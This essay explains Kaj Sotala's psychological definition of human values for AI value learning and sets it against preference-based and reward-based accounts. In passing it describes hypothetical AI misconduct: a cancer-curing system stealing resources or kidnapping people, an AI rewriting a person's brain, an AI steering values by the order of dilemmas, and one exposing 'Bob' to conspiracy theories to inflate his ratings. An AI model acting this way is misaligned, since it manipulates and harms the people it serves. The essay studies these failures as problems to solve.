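# Kaj Sotala's psychological definition of human values for AI value learning

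## Why preferences were judged an inadequate definition of human values

Value learning is an approach to AI safety in which engineers build a system that first learns what humans value and then acts on it. Kaj Sotala thought the approach lacked a description of what human values are. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) argues that preferences, the standard notion in economics and decision theory, are an inadequate definition. It proposes instead that values are concepts people form from situations in which they received rewards. In this account, the good or bad feeling attached to such a concept encodes, at least in part, the brain's estimate of future reward.

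Sotala presented the paper at a workshop on AI, ethics and society at the 2016 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies the safety of advanced AI, called him one of its research associates in its announcement of the paper, *New paper*. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds AI safety research, describes him as working for another group, the Foundational Research Institute.

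The paper grew out of his earlier work on concepts. He had written a paper for AAAI's 2015 workshop on AI and ethics about machines that must act on fuzzy notions, such as well-being or rights, that nobody can strictly define. In the abstract, which he posted on the forum LessWrong under the heading *My new paper*, he suggests that the human brain forms its concepts by a fairly small set of rules, and that a machine using similar rules might arrive at similar concepts. He followed this with four forum posts from April 2015, the *Concept Safety* series (2015), and the third already outlined his definition of values. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Kaj Sotala*, lists a recommended grant of $20,000 from the Future of Life Institute for a project on teaching AI systems human values through human-like concept learning, with a literature review and experiments. The 2016 paper acknowledges funding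 from the institute and synthesizes other people's research, with no experiments of its own.

### What a value learner has to learn

The best-known statement of the problem is Nate Soares's *The Value Learning Problem* (2015), a technical report that MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced as the last of six on its research agenda. Soares, of MIRI, asks how to build a machine that reliably learns what to value and acts as its operators intended. He imagines a superintelligent system told to cure cancer. That goal alone does not rule out stealing resources or kidnapping people for experiments. A clever system could work out that its makers did not want this, but understanding their intentions would not give it a motive to follow them. People know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, and they use contraceptives anyway. Soares also doubts that anyone could write down by hand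 everything that matters in an outcome, so he considers systems that infer it from examples, much as engineers train a program to recognise cats without defining a cat.

Daniel Dewey had sketched such a learner in 2011. His agent does not know which utility function is the right one (a utility function, roughly, is a rule that gives each outcome a number). It keeps a pool of candidates, assigns each a probability, and takes the action with the highest weighted average:

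score of action a = P(U₁) × U₁(a) + P(U₂) × U₂(a) + …

where Uᵢ(a) is the score that candidate i leads one to expect from the action. Suppose a household robot wonders whether to tidy its owner's desk. It gives probability 0.7 to a function that scores tidying at 10, and 0.3 to a function that scores it at −30 because the owner knows where everything lies. Leaving the desk alone scores 0 on both. Tidying then comes to 7 − 9 = −2, and the robot leaves the desk alone.

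The arithmetic works for any probabilities, whatever their source. In *Desiderata for a model of human values*, a blog post from November 2015, Sotala calls Dewey's rule a reasonable starting point but objects that it gives neither the designers nor the AI a criterion for judging whether a candidate function is correct. Dewey leaves it to the designers to decide what counts as evidence. A forecast of rain can be checked against the next day's weather, but there is no such check on the robot's 0.7 until someone defines what it means for the owner to value a tidy desk.

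### Preferences, utility functions and rewards

Economics offers preferences as a ready definition of human values. A preference, in the sense that Sotala criticises, is a function that takes the state of an agent and of the world and returns the agent's choice between options. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent can compare any two options, never ranks them in a circle, and meets two further conditions on how it treats gambles, then it has a utility function, which gives each outcome a number such that the agent always picks the gamble with the higher expected number. Sotala grants that this approach has been of great use, because it relies only on the pattern of choices and so lets an economist model behaviour without knowing anyone's reasons. For the same reason, a preference has no inner structure to examine.

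Machine learning has a related procedure called inverse reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a reward is the immediate positive or negative signal that an agent gets in a state or for an action, and the reward function determines how much reward each state or action gives. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from the agent's behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) found that a large set of reward functions fits any given behaviour. For example, a function that gives zero reward everywhere fits all behaviour, since no action then does worse than another. They proposed picking a function that separates the observed behaviour as sharply as possible from its alternatives. This makes the problem solvable but doesn't show that the agent has the chosen function. Eren Sezener nonetheless equated a person's values with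 their reward function in 2015, and this was the nearest thing to a definition of human values for AI safety that Sotala knew of.

Sotala's own proposal depends on distinguishing reward from the value function, an agent's estimate of the total future reward it can expect from each state. In an example from *What are concepts for, and how to deal with alien concepts* (2015), state A yields a reward of 0, but the agent can move from A to state B, which yields 5. The value of A is therefore 0 + 5 = 5. (If later rewards are discounted, or counted for less, by a factor of 0.9, the value is 4.5.) An agent that considered only reward would have no reason to go to A. "Value" here is a technical term, and Sotala has to argue that it is connected to human values.

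### The four objections

Human choices break the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people may reverse a choice when the same options are worded differently. Sotala mentions this but says it is far from the most serious problem. That seems right, because the four difficulties he goes on to list would remain even if a person's choices were perfectly consistent.

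How far those difficulties apply depends on whether the target is preferences inferred from choices or utility functions in general. Such preferences are fairly narrow, but a utility function is only a rule that assigns numbers to outcomes, and a defender can count as outcomes what people feel, what they wish they wanted, and the whole history of a life. One commenter on the *Desiderata* post complained that it "strawmans" utility functions, but did not say how. Another argued that a utility function should be able to refer to states of knowledge as well as to the outside world. In that commenter's example, an AI oversees a simulated person and can look ahead to see how each decision will turn out. Whether the person's will is free might depend on what the AI allows itself to know. A reply, apparently Sotala's, agreed that human values often involve things that are hard to define as "objective"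 states of the world.

A drug addict may desire a drug and also desire not to desire it, an example Sotala takes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. An observer who infers the addict's preferences from behaviour will rank the drug highest. But a utility function over states of mind can rank freedom from the craving higher and treat the drug-taking as a failure to act on that ranking. The higher-order desire is therefore a problem for inferring preferences from choices, but not for utility functions. Inner conflict itself is harder for a utility function to represent. MIRI's announcement gives the example of a student with conflicting preferences about studying for an exam, whose decision may come from a messy, context-dependent process that doesn't involve comparing two numbers. A single utility function records only one ranking. One could give the student two functions and a rule for how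 they compete, but that is already a theory of what goes on inside the student.

Sotala's other example comes from *Less Is More* (Carlson, Davis and Leach, 2005), which tested self-control in preschool children. A child sees one tray with five treats and another with two. The child points at one tray, a "naughty monkey" puppet gets the treats in it, and the child gets the treats in the other, so pointing at five means receiving two. When asked beforehand, every child preferred the larger amount, and about nine in ten could say straight away who would get the treats they pointed at. The youngest three-year-olds still pointed at the smaller tray on only 49 per cent of trials, compared with 78 per cent for the oldest four-year-olds.

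Sotala says that three-year-olds frequently fail the task, and presumes that they would not want anyone to model them as preferring fewer treats. He concedes that the researchers did not report how the children felt about failing. The experiments support him more strongly than he claims, since the children had already said which amount they wanted. In a second experiment, with 128 three-year-olds, pictures of a mouse and an elephant stood for the small and the large amount. The success rate was 69 per cent with the pictures, against 49 per cent with real treats. The payoffs were identical, so how much the children valued treats poorly explains the difference; they apparently found it easier to hold back from pointing at a picture. However, three-year-olds as a group were close to chance, and in the first experiment their scores fell into two clusters, one of mostly successful children and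 one of mostly unsuccessful ones. Someone who pooled their choices would wrongly conclude that three-year-olds hardly care whether they get two treats or five, which differs from the error Sotala describes, that they prefer fewer.

**Inner experience.** The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguished "wanting", which is close to appetite or craving, from "liking", which is close to how good something tastes. The two have distinct neural processes, and an intervention can suppress one without affecting the other. Sotala finds it intuitive that behaviour people both want and like should matter more than behaviour they only want. This is a strong objection to inferring values from choices alone, since a compulsion and a pleasure can produce the same choice. It is a weaker objection to utility functions, because one that covers experiences can give pleasure any weight. The intuition is also disputable,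 since people put years into work they seldom enjoy, and many of them would object to an AI that valued the work less for that reason.

In the *Desiderata* post, Sotala calls a utility function implicitly static because it stays the same once someone has defined it. An AI that relied on one could not foresee how a person's values might develop, or warn of a choice that the person would later regret. His own definition of preference partly answers this objection, since it includes the agent's state as an input, and a different state may yield a different choice. But the definition doesn't explain how the state changes, and it is hard to see how data on choices alone could supply an explanation. London and Mohseni (2025) have since worked on this gap in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, which extends decision theory to agents that refine their values. Fixed values thus look like a simplification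 in the standard theory that formal methods can remove.

**New cases.** Sotala's longest example is an episode in American law, taken from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. Traditionally, a landowner controlled the land and everything above it, to any height. Aircraft raised the question of whether a landowner could forbid planes to cross overhead. Congress declared the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld the decision. Justice Douglas wrote for the majority that the traditional rule would expose every transcontinental flight to countless trespass suits. The landowners in the case, *United States v. Causby*, still had a valid claim, because military planes flew so low over their chicken farm that they could no longer raise chickens there.

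In the 2015 post on alien concepts, Sotala guesses at the reasons for the compromise that limited landowners' control of the air above their land. A plane flying high enough does the landowner no harm, a pilot who needed permission from everyone below could hardly fly at all, and a ban would have been nearly impossible to enforce before radar. These considerations concern what people wanted ownership for. A machine given only landowners' preference for unlimited control upwards would have lacked this information and could not have found the compromise.

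*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) treats values as a utility function, in which each value pairs an outcome with a number for how the person would judge that outcome on encountering it. An outcome is a set of complete possible worlds, so "the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" covers every world in which the tower stands there, whatever else varies. On this definition people already value things they have never thought about, and a landowner in 1850 had a number for air traffic. The function covers every outcome, but a learner sees only a few of the pairs and must guess the rest, and it will guess badly without knowing why the person values the outcomes seen so far. The hypothetical number is also not fully definite. Sotala remarks that an owner who had seen the benefits of flying at first hand might judge air traffic differently from one who had not.

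A utility function can represent any life, as its defenders say, because one can always define a function that gives 1 to exactly that history and 0 to every other. By that measure, the person who lived it maximised utility, however confused or miserable the life was. Since this form fits everyone, a value learner cannot use it to learn about a particular person until something else narrows down the candidate functions. For Sotala, that has to be a theory of how people come to value things. His value learner would still produce preference rankings, but it would compute them from its model of the person. Current practice also weakens the straw man objection somewhat. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, reports that alignment strategies still tend to treat preferences as concrete manifestations of values, and a preference-aligned machine as a value-aligned one, while a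 growing number of philosophers question the assumption.

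## How reward is said to turn concepts into values

An animal can learn which actions lead to hunger or pain, but it cannot learn to maximise its number of descendants, because it cannot observe how many an action will bring. Sotala therefore starts from the idea that evolution shaped the reward function by favouring animals that felt rewarded by whatever had helped their ancestors reproduce.

The formal version comes from Singh, Lewis and Barto's *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009). Take a learning agent, a set of reward functions it might have, and a range of environments it might live in. An agent with reward function r, living in one of these environments, produces a history h. A fitness function F gives each history a number, which the agent never sees. The optimal reward function r* is the one with the highest expected fitness over the environments:

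r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

This function can reward things that add nothing to fitness directly. In one simulation, an agent on a six-by-six grid gains fitness only in time steps when it is not hungry. Drinking adds no fitness directly, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, and every one that beat the best purely food-based function also penalised thirst. The size of the penalty mattered, because an agent rewarded too much for drinking did not eat often enough.

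Sotala uses their other simulation, which includes something like a childhood. The grid holds two boxes, and food in a closed box escapes unless the agent eats it on the step right after opening. For the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps, the boxes contain no food, so nothing the agent does can raise its fitness. The best of 54,000 reward functions still favoured opening boxes, giving a hungry agent −0.01 while one box stood half open and −0.05 otherwise. Agents with this function learned to open boxes in the first half of their lives and could eat as soon as food appeared, whereas agents rewarded only for eating had to learn the whole skill at that point.

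For Sotala, this explains why people enjoy play and curiosity for their own sake. It doesn't explain how people come to value generosity or land ownership, because Singh and colleagues treat the reward for opening boxes as innate rather than secondary. An agent learns to attach secondary reward to whatever predicts an innate reward. Singh and colleagues also found r* by having a computer try every function on a list. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) comes closer to real evolution because its reward functions change through simulated births and deaths, though they stopped evolving when there was too much food.

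### From rewarding situations to concepts with a feeling attached

An animal in a new situation has to judge which earlier ones it resembles. Suppose an action in state s1, such as eating at a fruit tree, gives a reward, and the animal can reach s1 in one step from any of the states s2 to s5. Sotala expects the animal to form a common concept for s2 to s5, something like "near the fruit tree", and expects this concept to be more similar to the concept for s1 than to the concept for a place many steps away. Value functions also support this grouping. If the fruit is worth 10 and each step of delay reduces its value by a tenth, then s2 to s5 are all worth 9, however different they look.

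Sotala cited as evidence a program that DeepMind published in 2015, which learned to play 49 Atari games from the screen and the score. He called it possibly the most sophisticated general-purpose AI of its time. According to his 2015 post on alien concepts, it matched or beat human-level play on 29 of the games. In Space Invaders, the program's internal representations of two screens were close together when the screens had similar values, even if they looked different. Screens that looked alike but differed in value were represented further apart.

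The Atari result is weaker evidence than it seems, because DeepMind had trained the network to output values, so its internal states could hardly avoid being grouped by value. One reader of the post doubted that the program had any concept of a ship or a shield, and thought that human players would adapt quickly if the ship had to shoot downwards from the top of the screen. Sotala added that people also form concepts without any reward, by building models of their surroundings. The result shows that learning from reward can organize a network's internal states by value, but not whether the human brain organizes its concepts this way.

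Sotala then defines human values as "concepts which abstract over situations in which we've previously received rewards". He adds that people come to value these concepts and their associated situations for their own sake. If affect, the felt pleasantness or unpleasantness of a concept, encodes the value function, a person deciding whether to visit the fruit tree would not need to add up future meals, because the thought of the place would already feel good.

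Several kinds of evidence fit this suggestion. As Sotala reports, Benthin and colleagues found in 1995 that high-school students' feelings about images of health-related behaviours predicted how much the students engaged in those behaviours. In a 1996 survey of American adults by Peters and Slovic, feelings about nuclear power predicted support for it independently of people's general worldview. Psychologists call this reliance on immediate feeling the affect heuristic. The studies link affect to choice, but they do not test whether affect forecasts reward. Their results would have been the same if the feelings merely reflected what people had heard from friends or read in newspapers.

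An experiment on rats by Tindell and colleagues (2009) comes closer to such a test. Rats normally dislike and avoid intense salt. When their bodies lack salt, they want and like it, and they want it even before they have tasted it in that state. Sotala takes this as a sign that the brain recomputes affect to suit the body's state, as one would expect if affect encodes a value function.

The experiment is also a problem for Sotala's account. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* points out that laboratory animals almost never experience sodium deficiency, so the rats had never benefited from salt before. A value function that learns only from past reward would still rate salt as bad. *Reward Bases* addresses this by proposing that the brain keeps a separate learned value for each type of reward and weights it by the body's current needs. If a cue predicts one unit of salt, and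 the weight on salt jumps from −1 to +3, the cue's value changes from −1 to +3 with no new learning. The model is meant to capture such instant changes in dopamine activity and behaviour, which standard reinforcement learning cannot describe. (Dopamine is a chemical messenger that many neuroscientists connect with learning from reward.) So affect may well track future reward, but by a different calculation from the one Sotala describes.

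His remaining example is a person who is afraid of snakes and turns down invitations to the zoo. The person then grows anxious about situations where they might be invited, and then about whatever leads to those situations. A reinforcement learner passes value backwards in the same way. If meeting a snake is worth −10 and each step back shrinks the value by a tenth, the zoo is worth −9 and the invitation −8.1. The example comes from a 2005 therapy book by Hayes and Smith and is an illustration, not an experiment. A person who knows that zoos keep snakes could also work out the danger by reasoning, though that would not explain why the fear spreads gradually.

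### What emotions add

Fruit and snakes can be recognised by their physical features, but many of the situations people care about cannot. For these, Sotala turns to appraisal theory, which holds that emotions result from how people evaluate events. A person feels sad, for instance, when they judge that they have lost something they value. Roseman and Smith, whom he quotes, note that the death of a parent and the birth of a child can both cause sadness if a person appraises them alike, even though the two events look and sound nothing alike. A learner could therefore use appraisals to decide which situations to group together. Sotala adds that the emotions triggered by appraisals are probably rewards and punishments themselves, since evolution would have made it pleasant to be in desirable states.

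Marinier and Laird built a simple agent of this kind in 2008. It drew on a program that *A computational unification of cognitive behavior and emotion* (Marinier, Laird and Lewis, 2009) describes as combining appraisal theory with a theory of how the mind controls behaviour. In a toy environment, the agent with emotions learned faster than a standard one. Its appraisals gave it continuous feedback on its progress, whereas the standard agent got no feedback until it reached the goal. Any continuous feedback on progress would probably have helped, so the result is weak evidence about human emotions in particular.

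The account may also be circular, because an appraisal that "something valued is lost" presupposes that the person already values something. Zhang, Broekens and Jokinen (2023), in *Modeling Cognitive-Affective Processes with Appraisal and Reinforcement Learning*, instead explain appraisals through changes in values. They express three appraisals, including whether an event matters to a goal and whether it helps, in terms of the updates that a reinforcement learner makes to its values. Sotala could answer that innate rewards create the first values and that appraisals based on these values then supply further reward, but he does not spell out such an order.

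### Why a value learned from praise should fade

The 2015 post has an example that tests the whole mechanism: parents praise a child for sharing toys. Let V be the value that the child attaches to sharing, r the reward on a given occasion, and α the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far one experience shifts the estimate. After each occasion,

V ← V + α(r − V)

*Decisions bias future choices by modifying hippocampal associative memories* fits rules of this form to the choices of human volunteers. With r = 10 for praise and α = 0.5, the value of sharing rises from 0 to 5, then 7.5, then 8.75. If the parents then stop praising, r is 0 and the value drops to about 4.4 the next time and 2.2 the time after. Before long, the child has no reason to share.

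Sotala's account has to explain intrinsic values, which people keep even after they no longer lead to the original reward. He distinguishes these from instrumental values, which lose their appeal at that point. For example, he observes that parents do not have to praise sharing indefinitely, because the child eventually wants to share. But a value function is by definition an estimate of future reward. If something is valued only because it predicts reward, it is instrumental, and an accurate learner will stop valuing it once it no longer leads to reward.

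In the 2015 post, the answer was that praising children "actually modifies their reward function", so that they get some pleasure from generosity itself. Sotala reasoned that evolution could hardly write something as complicated as social status into an infant's brain, but an infant could learn to find status rewarding by associating it with simpler rewards. If sharing has come to give a pleasure of 6 by the time praise ends, V falls from 8.75 to about 7.4, then 6.7, and levels off at 6. A commenter objected that no such change was necessary, since the value function of any practical reinforcement learner stores the worth of whatever leads to reward. That is true while the praise lasts, but it doesn't explain why the value would survive afterwards. The 2016 paper describes concepts as "becoming imbued with reward" but gives no rule for when this happens.

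Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, have since simulated agents that internalize a caregiver's rewards. The agents learned to reach a green square on a small grid, where the caregiver rewarded them for arriving. After 6,000 episodes the caregiver left, and a standard agent soon stopped reaching the square. A modified agent had also trained a second network to predict the caregiver's rewards, and once alone it treated the predictions as rewards. It kept reaching the square as well as an agent whose caregiver stayed. The result also held when the caregiver rewarded the agent for another player's success, which required the agent to move a boulder out of that player's way. When the second network had only a twelfth of the training data, however, the agent walked in loops that earned it internal reward, and it reached the square less often.

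The simulation shows that Sotala's 2015 idea can work, but it covers a slightly different case. The agent switches to its internal reward only when the caregiver is absent, whereas parents who stop praising a child are usually still present. If the caregiver stayed but stopped rewarding it, the agent would receive nothing and unlearn the behaviour like any other. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner also note that an agent rewarded for moving the boulder would learn to value moving boulders, unless it could infer what the reward was for. A child praised for sharing might likewise come to value either sharing or pleasing adults, and Sotala's definition does not determine which.

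Emotions could also sustain a value without its original reward. A child first praised for sharing may see a friend's delight and feel proud, and these new rewards may replace the praise. Sharing would then meet Sotala's test for an intrinsic value, since it is no longer linked to the original reward. But it would still depend on other rewards, and the value would fade if the child's friends stopped being delighted.

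### Liking, wanting and the value function

Affect could refer to liking, the pleasure of having something, or to wanting, the motivation to get it. Sotala focuses on liking because he thinks it indicates which values matter most to people. He calls this a "preliminary conjecture" that needs further investigation.

It looks doubtful as a claim about the brain. The pleasure of eating a treat resembles r, the reward of the moment. The pull a child feels on seeing the jar resembles V, because it concerns reward still to come. The technical name for this pull is incentive motivation, and Singh and colleagues draw a close parallel between it and the way differences in value steer an agent from one state to the next. In the salt experiment, too, the wanting came before the taste. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that a taste of salt normally lowered the activity of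 rats' dopamine neurons below its usual level. After the rats had lost sodium, the same taste produced larger peaks than sugar had.

Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge (2009), in *Dissecting components of reward*, divide reward further into liking, wanting and learning, and place prediction under learning. Wassum, Ostlund and colleagues (2009) question the common assumption that the same neural machinery determines how good a food tastes and how much reward value it has. If they are right, a value learner could measure liking perfectly and still miss what the brain uses to choose.

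Sotala has a partial defence. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, cues that predict a pleasant reward trigger wanting and, to a degree, liking. Just thinking about sharing could therefore already bring some pleasure. But Sotala's main reason for choosing liking over wanting is ethical. He thinks an AI should serve what people enjoy rather than what they crave. That may be a good principle, but experiments on rats cannot establish it, and it fits poorly in a definition that is also meant to describe how the brain guides behaviour.

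### Whether the brain has a value function at all

In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021), the neuroscientists Hayden and Niv argued that the brain does not by default make choices by giving each option a value on a scale common to all goods. Many researchers had located such values in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead. But in the original finding, neurons responded weakly to an option when it was paired with a better one and strongly when it was paired with a worse one. This suggests that the neurons recorded a preference between the available options. Hayden and Niv also knew of no experiment that had tested whether two offers of 0.05 ml of juice produce the same activity as one offer of 0.10 ml, which they consider a critical test.

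They propose instead that the brain learns directly what to do. Suppose four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. Such a learner may end up always taking the third action, with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It gets as much juice as possible, but its weights don't show that the fourth action is just as good or that the second is better than the first. Human errors are consistent with this account. Palminteri and colleagues (2015) had people learn which of two options won more often and, separately, which of two others lost less often. When the researchers later mixed the pairs, people tended to choose the better option from the losing pair over the worse option from the winning pair, even though an option that sometimes wins is worth more than one that sometimes loses.

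Sotala's theory is compatible with more of this than one might expect. Hayden and Niv say they mean the worth of a single item, which is closer to r than to V, and a footnote restricts their discussion to wanting. In the best-known model of direct learning, the actor-critic, an "actor" learns what to do and a "critic" learns how much future reward to expect from each state, which is a value function in Sotala's sense. The feeling attached to a situation could be the critic's estimate. The theory still has a problem if the brain's valuations change with the available alternatives. Sotala allows affect to vary with context, but sharing itself would then have no stable value.

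The reward function is no more secure. De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, a talk given in May, still asks what, if anything, it corresponds to in human beings. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, had described the difficulty in 2019. A video game awards points, but nothing in nature does. The taste of an apple is a sensation, and the animal has to work out for itself what it is worth. They propose that people carry setpoints, or desired states, and that reward is progress towards them:

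reward = distance to the setpoint before − distance after

Suppose someone is 3 units short of food and 4 short of water, which by Pythagoras puts them 5 units from the setpoint. Drinking 4 units of water reduces the distance to 3, a reward of 2. Eating 3 units of food reduces it to 4, a reward of 1. For someone who isn't thirsty, the same water would bring no reward. Juechems and Summerfield think that people also learn setpoints for things like financial stability and moral worth. A child who wants to be generous would then find sharing rewarding even without praise, so the value would persist as Sotala's account requires. But the value would come from a goal rather than from accumulated past rewards, and how the child acquired the goal would still need explaining. Juechems and Summerfield concede that liking alone drives some behaviour, as when people take another bite of dessert after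 they are full.

The brain may also learn from reward in several ways at once, a possibility that Sotala lists among the shortcomings of his framework. O'Doherty, Cockburn and Pauli, in *Learning, Reward, and Decision Making*, review evidence for a goal-directed system, which uses a model of the world to predict consequences, and a habitual one, which repeats actions that were rewarded before. Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, found signs of both in rats. When the rats were full, a food cue triggered less dopamine release even before they could learn anything new about the cue, but not every part of the dopamine response followed this goal-directed pattern.

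A child who keeps sharing after the praise has ended may have come to value generosity, or she may be repeating a habit that no longer reflects a value. An observer could not tell which from her behaviour alone. On Sotala's account, the difference should lie in how she feels about sharing, so a test would have to measure her affect as well as how much she shares.

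## How an AI would learn and use these values

Sotala outlines his value learner but gives no algorithm. The AI would first find out what a particular person experiences as rewarding. It would then build a map of the person's concepts, with an affect value for each, and use the map to rank possible outcomes. If it was unsure about an outcome, it would simulate how much reward the person would get from living in it. It would also test its own plans against the person's present values.

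### From sources of reward to a decision

Sotala's sources of reward include physical events such as food and pain, the pleasant or unpleasant side of emotions, and moral intuitions. He suggests that another source may be the needs for competence, autonomy and relatedness, which everyone has according to self-determination theory. He expects the AI to discover each person's sources once it has "a suitable definition of sources of reward", but he does not supply that definition. Without it, the AI could not tell whether a woman finds the sea rewarding in itself or only associates it with childhood holidays. The AI might also count the same feeling twice, because Sotala treats moral intuitions both as sources of reward and as concepts that have already acquired affect.

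To build the map, the AI has to measure affect, and Sotala does not say whether it should ask people, watch their faces or scan their brains. Only asking people would miss some values, because he allows any concept to be a value, even one a person holds unconsciously. A single number per concept would not be enough, since affect changes with hunger, fear and other states.

The AI would then rank outcomes using mechanisms similar to the brain's. Suppose the woman is thinking of moving to an island, and her affect is +6 for the sea, +4 for quiet and −8 for distance from her friends. If the AI adds the numbers, the move scores +2 and she should go, but if it goes by the strongest feeling alone, she should stay. Sotala does not choose between such rules.

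She has never lived on an island, so the AI might simulate her life there and estimate how she would come to value it. Whether the move is worthwhile depends on how many years the AI considers. If the first year brings −20 and every later year +5, the move is a net loss over three years and a net gain over ten.

An AI that maximized only simulated reward would do best by rewriting the woman's brain so that she enjoyed everything. Sotala's safeguard draws on Paul Christiano's idea of approval-directed agents, which choose actions that their overseer would approve of. The AI checks whether the woman, given her values, would approve of the scenario in which it rewrites her brain, and it must not do so if she wouldn't. This rules out the plainest cases, but her reaction may depend on the description, since "altering your brain" sounds alarming and "curing your homesickness" does not, even if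 both refer to the same operation. Sotala does not say which description the AI should test.

### Moral intuitions and the sibling story

People's values often conflict, so the map may not produce a consistent ranking. To deal with this, Sotala uses psychologist Jonathan Haidt's social intuitionist model, in which moral judgments usually come from quick, automatic feelings of approval or disapproval, and people mostly look for reasons afterwards.

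Haidt's best-known illustration is a story about a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, who decide to have sex once while on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer as a result. Most people immediately say this was wrong. They mention birth defects, then remember that the siblings used contraception. Haidt used the term "moral dumbfounding" for holding on to a judgment without being able to support it.

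Sotala thinks the reaction shows that the concept of sex between siblings carries strong negative affect, perhaps because of an evolved aversion. Culture can also shape such feelings. Haidt describes temples in Orissa, India, where foreigners and dogs may come near the entrance, worshippers who have bathed may enter the courtyard, and only the priest may enter the inner sanctum. Children who grow up with such rules may later find ideas of sacredness self-evident. Haidt also thinks that intuitions fade when a culture neglects them, and that people absorb norms from their peers, perhaps most lastingly between ages 9 and 15.

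The evidence for dumbfounding has weakened since Haidt and his colleagues first reported it in an unpublished study of about thirty students, 68 per cent of whom still condemned the siblings at the end of the interview. In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) suspected that people did not believe the story. They asked 24 students to rate from 0 to 100 how believable it was that the relationship would not suffer, and the average answer was about 25. In a second study, 21 of 28 students disapproved of the siblings' behaviour. Fifteen of these said at some point that they had no strong reason, yet all 21 doubted that the act would have no bad consequences. Many later said they had felt pressure to drop the argument about harm or had thought they were supposed to assume there was none.

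In a third study, with 53 students, the researchers looked for people who accepted that the siblings had done no harm and also thought that breaking a norm is wrong only if it harms someone. Fourteen students met both conditions, and four of them had condemned the siblings. After interviews, only one still condemned them without resolving the contradiction.

Later work found more dumbfounding than this, though much less than Haidt had. McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017), in *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, measured rates of 20 and 16 per cent in two studies. McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, gave people the option "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason". On the sibling story, 7 of 42 Chinese and 33 of 181 Indian participants chose it. The Indian figure rose to 47 for a story in which someone pushes a man off a bridge to save five others, so the effect isn't limited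 to sexual taboos. McHugh, Zhang and colleagues also report that the method Royzman and colleagues used to exclude people with reasons has a false exclusion rate of 50 per cent.

Sotala's account requires feelings to drive many judgments, even if dumbfounding is rare, and the evidence for this is mixed. In Royzman and colleagues' third study, doubts about the siblings' future relationship predicted disapproval, while disgust no longer did once the analysis included those doubts. A value learner that recorded only the bad feeling about incest would miss these doubts and could not foresee how new evidence might change the judgment. But the researchers concede that people may infer harm because the act already seems wrong to them. McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task*, tested 1,686 people and found that an extra mental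 task made them give fewer reasons but did not change their judgments. This fits Haidt's model, although people might have formed their judgments by reasoning long before the experiment.

### How the order of dilemmas can change a person's values

Haidt allows that people reason when their intuitions conflict. Abortion may feel wrong to someone when they think about the fetus and right when they think about the woman. They then go back and forth, building a case for each side, until one feels right. Sotala suggests that an AI could use this model to predict how someone would settle a conflict. It could also consider far more intuitions at once than the person can, and point out scenarios they overlooked.

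Sotala notes that if the losing intuition becomes weaker, the outcome may depend on which dilemma comes first. Suppose a person's intuitions have the strengths in the first row below, the stronger one wins each dilemma, and the loser's strength drops by 2.

| | Loyalty | Fairness | Thrift |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Loyalty against fairness, then fairness against thrift | 5 | 0 | 3 |
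| Fairness against thrift, then loyalty against fairness | 5 | 2 | 1 |

If the dilemma between loyalty and fairness comes first, fairness falls to 2 and then loses to thrift in the second dilemma. If the order is reversed, fairness beats thrift. The order of the same two dilemmas therefore determines whether the person ranks thrift above or below fairness. Sotala only suggests that losing intuitions may weaken, and cites no experiment that measured this.

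Sotala suggests that if there is no single correct set of values for a person to end up with, the AI might nudge the person towards values that are easier to satisfy, provided the person's existing values endorse the nudging. Some people would refuse because they want to discover an objective morality or settle their conflicts without help. He also imagines AI systems finding the values that most people could agree on and directing the world's population towards them.

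The consent condition is hard to apply. An AI that found thrift easier to satisfy than fairness could steer a person toward thrift just by raising the dilemma between loyalty and fairness first. She would settle both dilemmas herself and might approve of each conversation. For her consent to mean much, the AI would have to tell her where the sequence was likely to lead and what the other order would have produced. Changes in customs also affect people who never agreed to them, since each person can consent only for herself.

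*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies the general problem in a model where an AI can change how a person evaluates its actions. In one example, the AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates every later one at +100. His ratings total 0 after two exposures and +100 after three. An AI that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them will therefore make him a conspiracy theorist if it plans far enough ahead.

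Sotala's check would forbid this, because Bob's present values oppose it. But if Bob already believed the theories when the AI learned his values, an AI that kept to those values would continue exposing him to the theories, and would try to persuade him again if he changed his mind. Sotala wants to avoid this kind of lock-in, so the AI presumably has to consult Bob's latest values. Each change the AI makes to Bob's values would then affect whether he consents to the next one.

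Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose evaluations should count, such as those of the person at the start, at the end or at each moment. Each rule either permits influence that people may not want or leaves the AI able to do very little. The most cautious rule requires the AI's behaviour to be at least as good as doing nothing by every set of values the person could come to hold. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets this requirement.

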